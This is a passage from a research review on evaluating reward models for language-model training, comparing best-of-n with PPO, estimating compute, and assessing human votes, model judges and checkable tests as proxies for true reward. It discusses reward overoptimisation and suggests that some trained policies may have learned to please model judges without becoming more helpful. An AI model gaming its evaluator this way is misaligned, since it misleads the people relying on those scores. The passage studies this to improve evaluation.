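With such a series of checkpoints, the experimenter can compare reward models by how much overoptimisation they lead to, as well as by the final score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose judging benchmarks by how well they predict overoptimisation. They warn against making this the only goal, because the benchmark design that best predicts overoptimisation isn't always the best at predicting downstream performance.

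### Best-of-n as a cheaper trial

Best-of-n needs no training, whereas PPO needs a new training run for each reward model. All the reward models can also score the same answers. Ma and colleagues' experiment uses 16 answers to each of 2,830 prompts, or 45,280 answers. Each further reward model only has to score these, and the judge then assesses at most 2,830 top-scoring answers. Zhou and colleagues also use best-of-n for their downstream check and report that its results correlate positively with their benchmark.

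Ma and colleagues' results suggest that best-of-n can be a good guide to which reward model will train the best policy. Their best-of-16 and PPO rankings of six reward models differ only in the order of two neighbouring models, for a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Agreement that close is unlikely to be chance, although both rankings come from one small policy and one judge.

The size and even the direction of the effect were another matter:

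| Reward model | Starting policy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.136 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.136 | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-1B | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-8B | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-3B | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.136 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with every reward model, but PPO with InternLM2-20B cut the score almost in half. Four of the six policies scored below the starting policy in at least one subject area. Training on Skywork-8B raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but lowered it on society and culture questions from 0.138 to 0.022.

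Best-of-16 moves only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, while Ma and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty. A larger $n$ would be a harder test, but best-of-$n$ can only select from answers that the starting policy already writes. A developer could use best-of-$n$ to narrow the candidate reward models, then train on the best few to find out whether any of them does harm.

The amount of compute used in the published training runs is hard to compare. Ma and colleagues used four A6000 graphics processors, Chen and colleagues used 16 A100s, and Li and colleagues used 32 H20s, but total compute also depends on how many hours the processors ran.

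By a rough calculation, the judge would account for two thirds of the computation in a training run. Suppose the run has 100 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The judge then has to assess 102,400 answers, compared with about 3,000 assessments for a typical benchmark. Suppose also that the policy has 4 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and that the judge has 12 billion parameters and processes 2,800 tokens per comparison. At two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, judging an answer takes about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and writing it and training on it take $3.2 \times 10^{13}$. A reward model that outputs a score without a rationale would need less computation, mainly because it reads one answer at a time and writes nothing.

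### What stands in for the true reward

None of these experiments has a true reward like the score in an Atari game. Experimenters have to judge the resulting language model by human votes, model judges or questions with checkable answers, and the choice affects which reward model looks best.

How well a reward-model benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting policy can depend on how that policy is tested. Lai and colleagues used eight tests. Five have checkable answers, in mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and the other three are open-ended and scored by a model. The starting policy averaged 57.8 on the checkable tests and 47.4 on the open-ended ones. All six trained policies with published scores got worse on the checkable tests, averaging between 53.7 and 57.2, and better on the open-ended ones, averaging between 59.6 and 69.5. Across these six, fidelity on HelpSteer3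 has a correlation of 0.84 with the open-ended average but only 0.32 with the checkable average. Fidelity may mainly predict how highly model judges score a policy, though six policies are too few to be sure.

Human votes are the closest of the three to what reward models are supposed to capture, but individual votes are noisy and sensitive to style. PPE's preference set consists of votes by users of a public chatbot site. The best judge that Lai and colleagues tested agreed with 69.8% of these votes, compared with 93.4% of the labels in RewardBench 2. Noise shrinks the measured differences between reward models. If a random quarter of the votes went to the worse answer, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and a 10-point difference in real accuracy would show up as 5 points.

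Model judges are cheap and consistent, but like a gold reward model, they can share the errors of the reward model being tested. Ma and colleagues report that their judge preferred the same answer as people in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. These pairs were easy, because each was built so that one answer met the user's needs and the other did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the worse answers an average of 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.39. A judge that scores such answers too high could overrate a policy that learns to write them, even if the judge nearly always picks the better answer in a pair.

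The same problem affects the fidelity score. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also checked the judges' rationales against them. When Lai and colleagues tested it as a judge, it had by far the lowest share of unsound rationales, at 1.6% on PPE, although its accuracy there was only 62.7%. The share is probably so low partly because the model agrees with its own way of reasoning. Human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts, but they checked only 53 examples. Li and colleagues reduced the risk of shared errors by judging Arena-Hard with GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than the model their reward models were derived from.

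Tests with checkable answers avoid this kind of bias but measure only part of what people want. A program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs, but not that it would comfort someone who froze during a presentation. Lai and colleagues interpret the drop on checkable tests as a known trade-off in which a model loses some reasoning ability as it becomes more helpful in conversation. The policies may instead have learned to score well with model judges without becoming more helpful. A blind human comparison of a few hundred open-ended answers from the starting and trained policies could distinguish the two explanations.
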